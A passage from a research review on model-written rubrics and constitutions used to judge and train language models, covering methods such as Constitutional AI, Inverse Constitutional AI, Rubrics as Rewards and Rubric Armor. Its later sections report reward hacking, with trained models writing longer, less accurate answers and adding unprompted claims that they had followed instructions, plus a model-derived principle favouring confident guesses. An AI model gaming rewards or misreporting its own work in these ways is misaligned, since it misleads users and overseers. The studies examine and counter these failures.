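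| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Criteria written from the prompt alone made both judges much worse on both benchmarks. Adding sample answers recovered most or all of the loss, but in three of the four combinations of judge and benchmark, the judge still did slightly better without criteria. Splitting and filtering the criteria made both judges better than they were without criteria on both benchmarks, even when all criteria had equal weight. Giving less weight to overlapping criteria raised the scores further.

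The samples may also help by supplying correct answers, which has little to do with knowing what matters. Many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes finds one that GPT-4o misses. If the rubric writer copies that answer into a criterion, the judge receives part of the solution along with the standard.

When Sun and colleagues rebuilt RRD with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it scored 57.6 per cent on RubricBench, slightly below the judge's score with its own criteria. The rebuilt version needed 273,232 checks of sample answers to produce rubrics for 1,147 prompts, and the work has to be repeated for new prompts.

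Tkachenko and colleagues reached a similar result with GPT-5.1 as the rubric writer. On the RubricBench pairs where the two scores differed clearly, RRD picked the preferred answer 58.7 per cent of the time and the OpenRubrics writer 57.5 per cent. They did not test Support Vector Rubrics, so its much higher score on RubricBench still comes from only one group.

The two methods were further apart when Tkachenko and colleagues compared each method's rankings of answers with rankings from experts' rubrics. The average correlation was 0.39 for RRD and 0.17 for OpenRubrics. RRD had a larger model, sample answers and, for some tasks, material written by experts, while the OpenRubrics writer had only the prompt. In a test with a different trained writer, which Lv and colleagues had built for research reports, adding the sample answers and expert material without changing the model raised the average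 correlation from 0.25 to 0.30. The extra material therefore probably accounts for only part of the difference between RRD and OpenRubrics.

The four methods differ both in what they learn from and in what they use for a new prompt:

| Method | Learns from | For a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Support Vector Rubrics | About 35,000 labelled pairs | Selects stored criteria after reading the prompt |
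| OpenRubrics | Labelled pairs | Writes criteria from the prompt alone |
| Auto-Rubric | 70 labelled pairs | Uses the same list every time |
| RRD | Unlabelled sample answers | Writes criteria from the prompt and new samples |

Only OpenRubrics asks a model to write criteria from the prompt alone, and it did poorly in both of Tkachenko and colleagues' comparisons.

### Learning from rubrics that people wrote

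A model can learn what a good rubric contains from examples written by experts. Dhole used physicians' rubrics from HealthBench to compare several ways of teaching Qwen3-14B to write rubrics. The simplest was to put 20 randomly chosen rubrics for other health questions into the prompt. His own method, RubricRAG, instead looks up the 20 most similar questions and supplies their rubrics. He also tried supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the physicians' rubrics, and reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on similarity to those rubrics.

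The table gives results for 300 new conversations. The first two columns show how similar the model's rubrics were to the physicians' in wording and in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the rank correlation between scores from the two kinds of rubric.

| Method | Wording | Meaning | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.192 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Random examples | 0.237 | 0.548 | 0.466 |
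| Reinforcement learning | 0.248 | 0.551 | 0.331 |
| Supervised training | 0.253 | 0.481 | 0.457 |
| RubricRAG | 0.269 | 0.567 | 0.545 |

Supervised training, which Dhole calls the best of the training methods, was best only at matching the physicians' wording. Its rubrics were further in meaning from the physicians' than the untrained model's were. The trained model seems to have learned how physicians phrase a criterion better than how they decide what to include.

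Reinforcement learning brought the rubrics a little closer in meaning to the physicians' rubrics but made their scores agree less with the physicians' scores. The similarity measures compare only the text of the criteria, not the points attached to them, so a rubric can look much like the physicians' and still reward the wrong answers.

RubricRAG did best in all three columns without any training. For the woman in labour at a rural health post, its rubric included steps to take while waiting for transport, such as monitoring mother and baby, which the rubric written without examples largely omitted. RubricRAG's rubric still gave negative points to one criterion that describes good behaviour. Its rubrics were also more repetitive, for example rewarding an answer for recommending a transfer and then penalising it for failing to recommend one.

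Similar questions tend to need similar criteria, so many of the model's improvements may have come from the retrieved rubrics. This is useful where experts have already written rubrics for related questions, but it is weaker evidence that the model can find an unfamiliar criterion by itself.

Dhole also reports that RubricRAG's rubrics distinguished physicians' answers from deliberately bad ones better than rubrics written with random examples or none. But when Skalnes and colleagues repeated this test, even the physicians' own rubrics scored the physicians' answers higher only about 60 per cent of the time, so those answers are a poor standard.

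Experts may not need to write rubrics themselves. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a model drafts a rubric from experts' margin comments on a text, uses it to predict what they would say about particular passages, and revises it where the predictions are wrong. Experts already write such comments when they review, so comments may be easier to collect than rubrics. But experts comment on the drafts they see, so they may never mention a requirement that all of those drafts met.

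## Can a model write principles of conduct for its own training?

Besides rubrics for single tasks, developers use a set of written principles, called a constitution, to shape how a model behaves in every conversation. In the best-known method, people wrote the principles and the model only applied them. In later methods, the model supplies the principles too. Some of these methods improve the model's answers, but it is harder to show that a principle of conduct is right than to show that a rubric leads to the right verdict.

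### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote roughly ten principles and used them in two stages.

In the first stage, the model answers a request meant to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. Its first answer recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to criticise its answer according to a principle, and it replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. When they ask it to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea. They repeat the criticism and rewriting with principles drawn at random and train the model on the final versions.

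In the second stage, the model writes pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices are the preference data used to train a reward model. People still supply the labels for helpfulness.

The method depends on the model's ability to apply principles, and Bai and colleagues tested related skills beforehand. On 438 pairs of answers that differed in helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, larger models picked the better answer more often, and reasoning first helped them. Bai and colleagues did not test whether a model could have written the principles. They chose the principles themselves in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way and recommended that a wider group of people redo them. Anthropic (2023) later asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes,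 which the company used to produce a constitution of 75 principles.

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) also trains a model to apply principles that people supplied. The model learns to check and revise its drafts against whatever constitution it receives. Each training prompt comes with a random constitution drawn from a large pool of these principles, so the model cannot rely on a fixed set.

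### Principles as hidden steps

*Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) has the model find the principles itself. The method starts with prompts that already have a good reference answer. The model writes its own first answer, which is usually worse. The method treats the principle as a hidden step between the two, an unrecorded reason for changing the first answer.

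Suppose the model's first answer is the walking tour that climbs to the castle, and the reference is the level tour with benches. The model reads both and proposes several principles that might bring its answer closer to the reference, such as "consider physical limits". For each principle, it criticises its first answer and rewrites it, this time without seeing the reference. The system then calculates

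gain = similarity(rewrite, reference) − similarity(first answer, reference)

The similarity measure, Rouge-L, depends on how many words two texts share in the same order. If the first answer scores 0.30 against the reference and the rewrites for three principles score 0.42, 0.35 and 0.28, the gains are 0.12, 0.05 and −0.02. The system keeps the first principle and its rewrite. If no rewrite scores higher than the first answer, the system drops the prompt.

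The researchers then train the model on the first answer, the principle and the rewrite, but leave out the reference, so the model has to learn to state a useful principle without it. The trained model begins the next round with new prompts. This method is expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical technique that alternates between estimating something hidden and updating the model to fit the estimates.

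The experiments used 50,000 prompts in the first round and 10,000 in each of the next three. The table shows win rates, in per cent, on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor.

| Model | Before training | Rewrites only | Principles and rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.9 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 35.6 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.4 | 37.8 | 40.2 |

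Scores on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations marked out of 10, rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Training directly on the reference answers did not improve the AlpacaEval scores, so the method does more than teach the model to imitate those answers.

Most of the improvement came from learning the rewrites. Teaching the model to state the principle as well added 1.6 to 2.8 points. This gain may understate the value of the principles, because the model had used them to produce the rewrites.

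In another test, a separate judge decided which answer better followed the principle the trained model had stated. The trained models beat their original versions 68 to 73 per cent of the time. But a model that states "directness" as its principle and then answers more directly will win this comparison even if the user needed something else, so the test measures how well a model applies its stated principle.

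### The constitutions that models produced

The first step produces thousands of different principles. To make the list readable, Ramji and colleagues embed the principles, group those with similar meanings and keep the most central member of each group. Training on this reduced set worked about as well as training on all of them. The reduction also makes cheating less of a concern. A model that sees the reference could copy parts of it into a long principle, but a short, shared label leaves little room for that.

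The published lists contain 35 principles for Granite, 29 for Llama and 49 for Qwen. Clarity, conciseness and empathy dominate the Granite and Llama lists, probably because the training prompts included many requests for summaries and sensitive conversations. Some entries are too narrow for a constitution, such as "Recipe Variety" and a principle about understanding a pet's natural habitat, both from Granite's list. In Qwen's list, 22 of the 49 entries contain the word "clarity" or "clarify". These entries resemble the generic criteria that models write when asked what makes a good response.

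One of Llama's principles is more worrying. Although the same list includes "Transparency and Honesty", this principle recommends "a plausible yet incomplete answer or an educated guess" when information is not available. A model that followed it might make up an interest rate for a user who had forgotten to give one.

The selection method could easily produce such a conflict. It keeps a principle if it makes answers more like the references, and some of the references are answers that people preferred in existing collections. If those answers contain confident guesses, the method will keep a principle that favours guessing. Ramji and colleagues recommend that people examine the principles after each round to catch harmful ones.

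### A new set of principles for each prompt

A fixed constitution is often too general to settle a particular case. *SPRI* (Zhan, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a model write new principles for each prompt before it answers. A second model, the critic, comments on the principles and scores them from 1 to 5. The first model revises them until they score at least 4 or it has made four attempts. It then writes an answer, which the critic reviews against the principles in the same way.

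Zhan and colleagues evaluated the method in three ways. The first used 30 Reddit posts by people in distress. The models had to help each writer see the situation differently, a technique psychologists call cognitive reappraisal. GPT-4 rated how well the replies followed principles written by clinical psychologists.

The second test used BiGGen Bench, a collection of tasks with human-written rubrics. The models wrote their own rubric for each task and used it to score answers, and the researchers measured how closely these scores correlated with human scores. The table gives averages over four models in each test.

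| Guidance | Reappraisal, out of 10 | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Generic instruction | 7.6 | 0.35 |
| SPRI, without expert examples | 7.7 | 0.34 |
| SPRI, with expert examples | 8.0 | 0.39 |
| Expert principles or rubrics | 8.4 | 0.46 |

The experts' guidance was best on both measures. The reappraisal score favours it because GPT-4 checked the replies against those same expert principles. On empathy, SPRI averaged 4.7 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the experts' principles.

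SPRI's advantage depended on the examples it received. In the first test it was given one of the psychologists' principles, and in the second it was given three human-written rubrics for each type of task. Without these examples, its scores fell by about 4 per cent in the first test and 13 per cent in the second, and the second drop eliminated its advantage over a generic instruction. The two stronger models still gained a little from writing rubrics without examples, but the other two did worse. Zhan and colleagues consider the method robust because they regard both drops as small.

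For the third evaluation, Llama-3-70B wrote principles and answers for thousands of ordinary prompts, and the researchers trained six smaller models on the answers. They tested these models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Models trained on SPRI's answers scored 2.6 points higher on average than models trained on answers that Llama had revised without principles. The methods differed little on five other benchmarks. Training lowered the score of one version of Mistral-7B from 66 per cent to 56 or 58, depending on the prompts.

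A principle can improve truthfulness in general and still be doubtful in a particular case. In one published example, the question is whether the body becomes weaker without exercise. Under SPRI's principles, the answer should cover both sides, although a doctor would probably just say yes.

### Moral rules of thumb

Few of these principles concern right and wrong. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models on three moral reasoning tasks. In one example, a person reminds a colleague who crashed into their car to pay for the repairs. The model has to classify the situation under a moral foundation, a broad type of moral concern (here, fairness). It then has to write a rule of thumb, such as that people who crash into a car should pay to repair it, and predict the judgement that one should remind the colleague.

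The three tasks look like a direct comparison of recognising, producing and applying norms. The classifier was BERT, a small language model from 2018. It learned to classify its training examples but did much worse on new ones. Increasing the number of examples to 210,000 barely helped with this task, though it did help BERT tell positive from negative opinions.

Liu and colleagues blame the gap between what a text says and what it implies. In their data, throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding one's marijuana use from one's mother fall under the same moral foundation, but the two descriptions have almost no wording in common, so a model that relies on similar wording will miss the connection.

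For the other two tasks, they trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. On one dataset, Mistral's rules of thumb had a Rouge-L similarity of 0.21 to the human ones, which rose to 0.40 when the model named the moral foundation first. Naming the foundation therefore seems to help a model write the rule. Writing the rule had mixed effects on the model's judgements. The similarity of Mistral's judgements to the human ones doubled on one dataset, from 0.23 to 0.46, but fell slightly on the other, from 0.07 to 0.06.

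These figures cannot show whether producing a norm is harder than recognising one. The researchers scored classification by accuracy, but the rules by how much their wording overlapped with a human rule. "Make good any damage you cause" would score badly, though it is a sensible rule for the car accident. Putting a situation in the category of fairness is also different from telling a good norm from a bad one. A fairer comparison would use stronger models, show them a sound rule beside a subtly worse one, and have people judge the rules that the same models write.

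### Principles that fit and principles that are right

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run the original method backwards. They start with people's choices between pairs of answers and look for a constitution that would lead a judge to make the same choices:

find the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises agreement(people's choices, judge's choices given c)

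The method has five steps:

1. A model sees each pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
2. The system groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and says which answer the principle favours or that it is not relevant.
5. The system discards principles that do not help or rarely apply, and ranks the rest by their correct votes minus their incorrect ones.

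If a principle is relevant to 40 of 65 pairs, and favours the preferred answer in 28 of them and the rejected answer in the other 12, its score is 28 − 12 = 16. Without the last two steps, performance fell in all four settings that Findeis and colleagues tested.

In one test, the researchers took pairs of answers from a collection of human preferences and swapped the labels, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels on only 27 per cent of new pairs. With a constitution derived from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed on 66 per cent. The method thus found principles that fit bad choices as well as good ones, so a high score does not show that the choices were right.

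This difficulty is greater for values than for most rubrics. A developer can run a program to test it, or ask elderly visitors whether they managed the tour, but has no similar check for how neutral a model should be on a controversial subject. Findeis and colleagues tested a principle that puts neutrality ahead of giving information. It matched 58 per cent of the relevant choices in PRISM, a collection that concentrates on values and controversial topics, but only 41 per cent in Chatbot Arena. These figures describe what two groups of people chose, and a developer still has to decide how neutral the model should be.

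A constitution can mislead even as a description, because different principles may fit the same data equally well. For example, people who want thorough answers will make many of the same choices as people who simply like long ones. Findeis and colleagues stress that their method finds correlations and cannot show why anyone preferred an answer. They also warn that someone could choose a convenient explanation to make discriminatory claims about a group.

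A list of principles also does not specify how to combine them. As with rubrics, several minor points can outweigh an important one if each has an equal vote. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared a majority vote with a language model that judged by the same principles. The two agreed only 73 per cent of the time. Votes by different models also agreed 73 per cent of the time, while repeated votes by one model agreed 81 per cent of the time. Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a constitution together with the system that applies it.

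### Inspection and human review

Findeis and colleagues want to show people what is in the data, so the principles they recover do not need to be right. One of these principles favours answers that are "overly lengthy". It matched 57 per cent of the relevant choices in Chatbot Arena and 58 per cent in PRISM. Few people would put that in a constitution, but a reward model trained on the same choices could learn the preference without anyone noticing. A developer who sees it written down can delete it or correct the data. Bai and colleagues argued similarly for written principles in 2022, on the grounds that developers always choose some principles for a model, even if they leave them implicit.

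Models can also write drafts for people to edit, and Anthropic has used them in this way. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and it plays a central part in their training. Amanda Askell wrote most of it and Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts. According to the acknowledgements, several Claude models commented on drafts and, "in many cases", wrote the first version of a passage.

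This is good evidence that a model's drafts can be useful to expert editors. It is weaker evidence that a model could have produced the principles, because the acknowledgements do not specify which passages the models drafted, what instructions they received or how much of their text survived. People also decided what the document should cover. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to understand its situation so well that it "could construct any rules we might come up with itself", but they describe no test of whether it can.

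Anthropic asks current Claude models for feedback on the document and plans to do so more formally. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposes that the company commit to always consulting Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and to saying so publicly if it overrides either of them. However, a model's approval is not independent evidence if earlier versions of the document helped shape what it approves of.

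*Living constitutions* (2026) gives the public a larger role. Drawing on participatory design and citizen science, it proposes that people draft a national model's constitution together and keep revising it. This addresses the question of whose values count, which fitting to existing preferences cannot settle. The process must also leave the constitution stable enough to serve its purpose.

People reviewing a model's draft may still miss omissions, as they can with rubrics. A reviewer who reads Llama's list will probably notice the advice to make an educated guess, but may not notice that the list never mentions privacy, which Granite's and Qwen's lists both do. Qwen's list has no principle that mentions honesty, while the other two have one each. Comparing lists from several models is an easy way to find such omissions, though it cannot reveal a principle that all the models left out.

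## Does training on model-written criteria improve a model's answers?

Training on model-written rubrics usually raises a model's scores, even on rubrics written by physicians, but some of the increase can come from answers that meet the criteria without being better. An omission that reviewers miss can do more harm once the criteria are used as a reward. Most tests of rubrics use fixed pairs of answers, but in training a model writes thousands of new answers, which can expose flaws that no fixed pair would reveal.

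### The reward as a share of the criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* divides the weighted sum of the criteria met by the total weight:

reward(x, y) = (w₁·c₁ + w₂·c₂ + … + wₖ·cₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if answer y meets that criterion and 0 if not. The reward therefore runs from 0 to 1, however long the rubric is. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about common mistakes have a weight of 0.9, and an answer meets them by avoiding the mistake.

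When a rubric lacks a criterion, a false answer can get full marks. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model-written rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only the city's name, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia still gets full marks.

Training could come to favour the false answer, as a small extension of the example shows. Suppose the rubric gives a weight of 1.0 to naming Paris and 0.3 to adding a detail about the city. The last column adds a third criterion, weighted 1.0, that everything in the answer must be true.

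| Answer | Reward with two criteria | Reward with three |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| "Paris, a city on the Seine" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Paris, a city in Asia" | 1.00 | 0.57 |

With only two criteria, the false answer scores as high as the true detailed one and higher than "Paris" alone. A model that can't supply any other true detail about the city can still raise its reward by making something up.

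### Human-written and model-written rubrics

One experiment in *Rubrics as Rewards* trains Qwen2.5-7B on the same 3,500 HealthBench conversations with rubrics from different sources, then tests it on 1,000 other conversations using the physicians' rubrics.

| Source of the reward | Test score, per cent |
|---|---|
| Judge without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge comparing the answer with a reference answer | 31.7 |
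| Model-written rubrics, from the prompt alone | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9 |

Training on rubrics that a model wrote from the prompt alone improved answers about three quarters as much as training on the physicians' rubrics. When the model also had a reference answer, its rubrics did slightly better than the physicians', though the difference of 1.1 points on 1,000 conversations may be due to chance. A good reference answer also supplies some of the expertise that the rubric writer lacks.

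The researchers then compared rubrics written by several models that saw only the prompt. Training on GPT-4o's rubrics produced a score of 34.2 per cent, close to the result for the physicians' rubrics. Even training on rubrics from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters produced a score of 31.9 per cent.

These results look much better than those from RubricBench, where self-written criteria closed little of the rubric gap. Part of the difference may be that model-written rubrics help weak models more than strong ones. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and almost any sensible rubric will include things that its answers lack. Skalnes and colleagues, who treat their editing test as a rough stand-in for training, found little or no improvement when they started with answers from the much stronger GPT-5.6-Terra.

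In another test, leaving criteria about common mistakes out of the model-written rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2 per cent. The researchers suggest that such criteria are hard for a model to write because it has to anticipate how answers will go wrong.

Few studies compare training on model-written criteria with training on criteria written or revised by people. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that training on expert-curated criteria raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.756 to 0.795, but it has no matching run with model-written criteria. *RUBAS* (2026) compares human-revised and model-written rubrics for the safety of AI agents, but by scoring the same outputs with each rather than training a model on each. The human-revised rubric was generally stricter, which suggests that people had mainly tightened criteria that were too lenient or vague.

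### Higher rewards and worse answers

A model can earn an undeserved reward because the judge misapplies a good criterion or because the rubric lacks a criterion it needs. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with rubrics from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. One judge supplied the rewards, and a panel of three stronger models checked its decisions.

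With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rewards rose sharply while the panel's scores soon levelled off. Among criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit, the whole panel rejected 39 per cent of the credits early in the medical training and 65 per cent by the end. The judge's most common error was to accept an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected 15 to 21 per cent, with no upward trend.

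The better judge did not solve the second problem. Strong judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, but strong judges without a rubric preferred the original model's. After training, the answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. A longer answer with more claims meets more of these criteria, and an extra false claim lowers the score only if a criterion covers it, as in the Paris example.

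The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and no human judges compared the answers. The same training also kept improving the model's score on HealthBench, but the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench also consist largely of things to include, so they may have the same bias. However, judges without rubrics often favour longer answers, so their preference for the original model is harder to dismiss.

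Rewards can also change the style of a model's answers. Liu and Wang used 541 prompts with precise instructions to test models trained on rewards from different rubric systems. The original model ended 10 of its answers with a summary or an assessment of its own work. After training on rewards from Rubric-ARM, whose rubric writer had learned from correct verdicts, it did so in 133 answers, and 56 of these endings claimed that the answer had followed the instructions. The Rubric-ARM model failed 63 per cent of the instructions about capital letters, largely because of text it had added around the answer. A model trained on rewards from OpenRubrics failed 34 per cent of them and rarely added praise for its own work, so this side effect depends on the reward.

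Honesty is especially at risk when a task has no valid solution, because the rubric may still require a definite answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests this risk. On 45 such tasks selected as a stress test, even the best rubric writer's criteria rewarded a dishonest answer 36 per cent of the time. Rubrics based on a statement of which claims the evidence allowed never rewarded one. The exact rates are unreliable, since changing only the verification method raised one writer's rate from 33 to 76 per cent.

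### Attacking a rubric before training

RubricArmor, the method in *Rubric Armor*, looks for such flaws before training starts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish missing criteria from underspecified ones. For example, a criterion that requires an answer to define convergence is underspecified if it does not include the correct definition, because a judge may then accept a wrong one.

One copy of a model, the attacker, reads the task and the rubric and writes an answer meant to meet every criterion but fail the task. The attacker also describes the answer's fault. A judge checks whether the answer gets full marks. Another copy, which sees neither the rubric nor the scores, decides whether the fault is real and serious. If the attack succeeds, a third copy repairs the rubric. The system keeps the new version only if the bad answer fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the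 change. It repeats this for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted repair.

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote and repaired the rubrics in the main experiment. On average over nine test sets, the judge picked the better answer in 70.1 per cent of pairs with the first drafts and 77.1 per cent with the repaired rubrics. The best competing method reached 74.0 per cent. Repair hardly changed the number of criteria.

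The full gain in accuracy required the attacker to write deliberately bad answers. Accuracy rose to only 71.7 per cent when the attacker described possible faults without writing an answer that contained them, and to 72.8 per cent when it wrote answers that met the rubric but were not deliberately bad. This fits the finding that models are poor at spotting omissions by rereading a list. A missing criterion is much easier to notice when a bad answer, such as a tour that climbs to a castle, still gets full marks.

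The attacker still has to identify the climb as a fault. If neither the attacker nor the copy that confirms faults takes tired walkers into account, the rubric will not change. As with RRD, some of the improvement may also come from putting the right answer into the rubric, because the repaired criteria have to include the facts needed for judging.

To test whether better rubrics lead to better answers, the researchers used the rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 real user requests. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval and average scores on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench. "First drafts" are the rubrics before any attack.

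| Trained model | AlpacaEval: before | First drafts | RubricArmor | HealthBench-Hard: before | First drafts | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 | 18.2 | 24.3 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 30.2 | 33.6 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.4 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 37.9 |

The repaired rubrics gave better results than the first drafts in every case. The health scores are the stronger evidence, because the physicians' criteria were not used to write the rubrics or train the models. The adjustment for length also makes it less likely that the models won on AlpacaEval just by writing more. The results include no comparison with training on human-written rubrics.

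Accuracy on pairs only roughly predicted the results of training. TICK, an older checklist method, was slightly more accurate than the first drafts, at 71.0 per cent. But the two Qwen2.5 models did worse on AlpacaEval after training on TICK's rubrics than after training on the first drafts.

### Growing a rubric as a tree

*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTS-Hybrid, a method that, like RRD, divides broad criteria into narrower ones to avoid omissions. It starts with overall quality and expands the most important branch first. It stops expanding a branch when a judge can check it as a single criterion.

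At each step, the model proposes several ways to divide a criterion. The system discards any proposal that is vague, irrelevant or repetitive, or that leaves out part of the original requirement. Two judges then apply the remaining proposals to six sample answers of varying quality. The system chooses the proposal whose criteria best separate the answers, lead the judges to agree and do not duplicate one another. Finally, it checks the whole rubric for gaps and gives each criterion a weight.

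The order of these checks matters. When Qian and colleagues chose criteria only by how they performed on sample answers, 18 per cent of those chosen were invalid for the task. A criterion can separate good answers from bad ones by accident, as a check for ten sights might. Checking what each criterion meant first removed all the invalid ones and kept part of the improvement in separating good answers from bad.

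Growing a tree covered only slightly more of the experts' criteria than writing lists. According to one judge, the tree covered 57.4 per cent, compared with 52.2 per cent for a single list and 56.8 per cent for lists produced with the same number of model calls. According to another judge, the figures were 43.9, 42.1 and 41.1 per cent respectively.

Because the full procedure is slow, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to write similar rubrics in one step. After training, its accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 69.1 to 69.4 per cent, which is too small a difference to show that the model learned to write better criteria. Training on rubrics from three other sources lowered its accuracy, so the clearest advantage of the ARTS-Hybrid rubrics is that training on them did not.

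The effect on answers was also small. Qwen3-4B scored 38.1 per cent on HealthBench before training and 38.9 per cent after training with ARTS-Hybrid rubrics as the reward. Training with rubrics written in one go left the score at 38.1 per cent. Training with what Qian and colleagues call "expert" rubrics raised it to 38.3 per cent. A language model wrote these rubrics too, which came from OpenRubrics, so the experiment does not compare human-written with model-written rubrics.

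The way a model builds its rubrics mattered more in *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains a model for creative and other open-ended writing. Rubrics built in stages, by first finding criteria and then consolidating them, led to better writing than rubrics written in a single call. The difference was about twice the gain from adding reinforcement learning to the single-call method. The rubrics also guided the model while it wrote, so not all of the benefit came from using them as rewards.

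### One model that reasons and writes the rubrics

In these experiments, the rubric stays fixed while the model learns. By contrast, *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLCER, a method in which one model learns both to solve mathematics problems and to write criteria for its own reasoning. The criteria describe how to think, for example by avoiding needless detours. A separate model, which does not change during training, checks whether the reasoning meets them.

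The model solves each problem several times, and the system compares two lists. The list z records which attempts reached the right answer, and v records which attempts met a given criterion. The criterion counts only if

correlation(v, z) > 0.2

Suppose the first two of four attempts are right and the last two are wrong. If attempts 1, 2 and 4 include a check of the result, the correlation between checking and being right is 0.58, so the system counts a criterion about checking. If attempts 1 and 3 begin with a formula, the correlation is 0, so the system ignores a criterion about beginning with a formula. It also ignores any criterion that every attempt meets.

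As a solver, the model receives 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus up to 1 for meeting the valid criteria. As a rubric writer, it is rewarded for the share of its criteria that are valid.

RLCER raised the average score on seven tests by about 1.3 points for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.9 points for one with 4 billion, compared with training on right answers alone. Each model did worse on one of the tests. The criteria also became more closely related to correct answers as training went on, but only when the rubric writer was rewarded.

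The training loop's outside guidance comes mainly from the known answers. In one test, Sheng and colleagues removed the direct reward for right answers and the model still improved, whereas random rewards did not help. But the known answers still determined which criteria counted, so the model was not learning from its own standards alone. The separate checker and the initial training on a stronger model's examples also guided it.

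Even with known answers, a valid criterion may describe a symptom of good reasoning rather than a cause. For example, wrong attempts may wander more, but a model that learns to write shorter reasoning will not necessarily be right more often. The risk is greater without known answers. Shan and Shao warn that when a model and its rubrics change together, errors can reinforce each other and the criteria can drift from their original purpose. A walking tour has no answer key, so we can't test whether a criterion about rest breaks correlates with correct answers. Sheng and colleagues leave open whether their method would work on such tasks. Motwani and colleagues trained a model on its own judgements of stories, but people had supplied the criteria.

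### When good criteria conflict

A rubric can contain only good criteria and still fail to settle which answer is better. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, use the question "How can I get to campus?" One answer says that walking is free and that the bus is faster for longer trips. The other recommends a single option in a few words. The rubric has four criteria, and each answer meets two:

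| Criterion | Met by | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Longer answer | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | Longer answer | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Shorter answer | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Shorter answer | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with the first set of weights and loses by the same margin with the second. If the rubric allows both sets, it supports neither verdict. Pan and colleagues accept an answer as the winner only if it wins under every weighting the rubric allows.

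Researchers tested whether judges notice when a rubric does not determine a winner. The judges saw only which answer was better on each of five criteria. Under the instructions, they could choose an answer only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and they could not count which answer won on more. Six open models, answering without reasoning, made no mistakes when the criteria agreed. When the criteria conflicted, they still chose a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the order, and that answer always won on more criteria.

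Reasoning almost eliminated these errors in a similar test with three open models, but it could not supply a priority that the rubric lacked. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger model, full answers and no rule for resolving conflicts. The model chose a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts, and in 119 of those it did not state the priority behind its choice. When given an explicit rule to withhold a verdict, it never chose a winner.

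Withholding a verdict is difficult in training because every answer needs a reward. The weights in the reward formula therefore determine which criteria training favours, even if nobody considered them carefully. *Rubrics as Rewards* got its best overall results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score, which leaves the weighting of the criteria to the judge.

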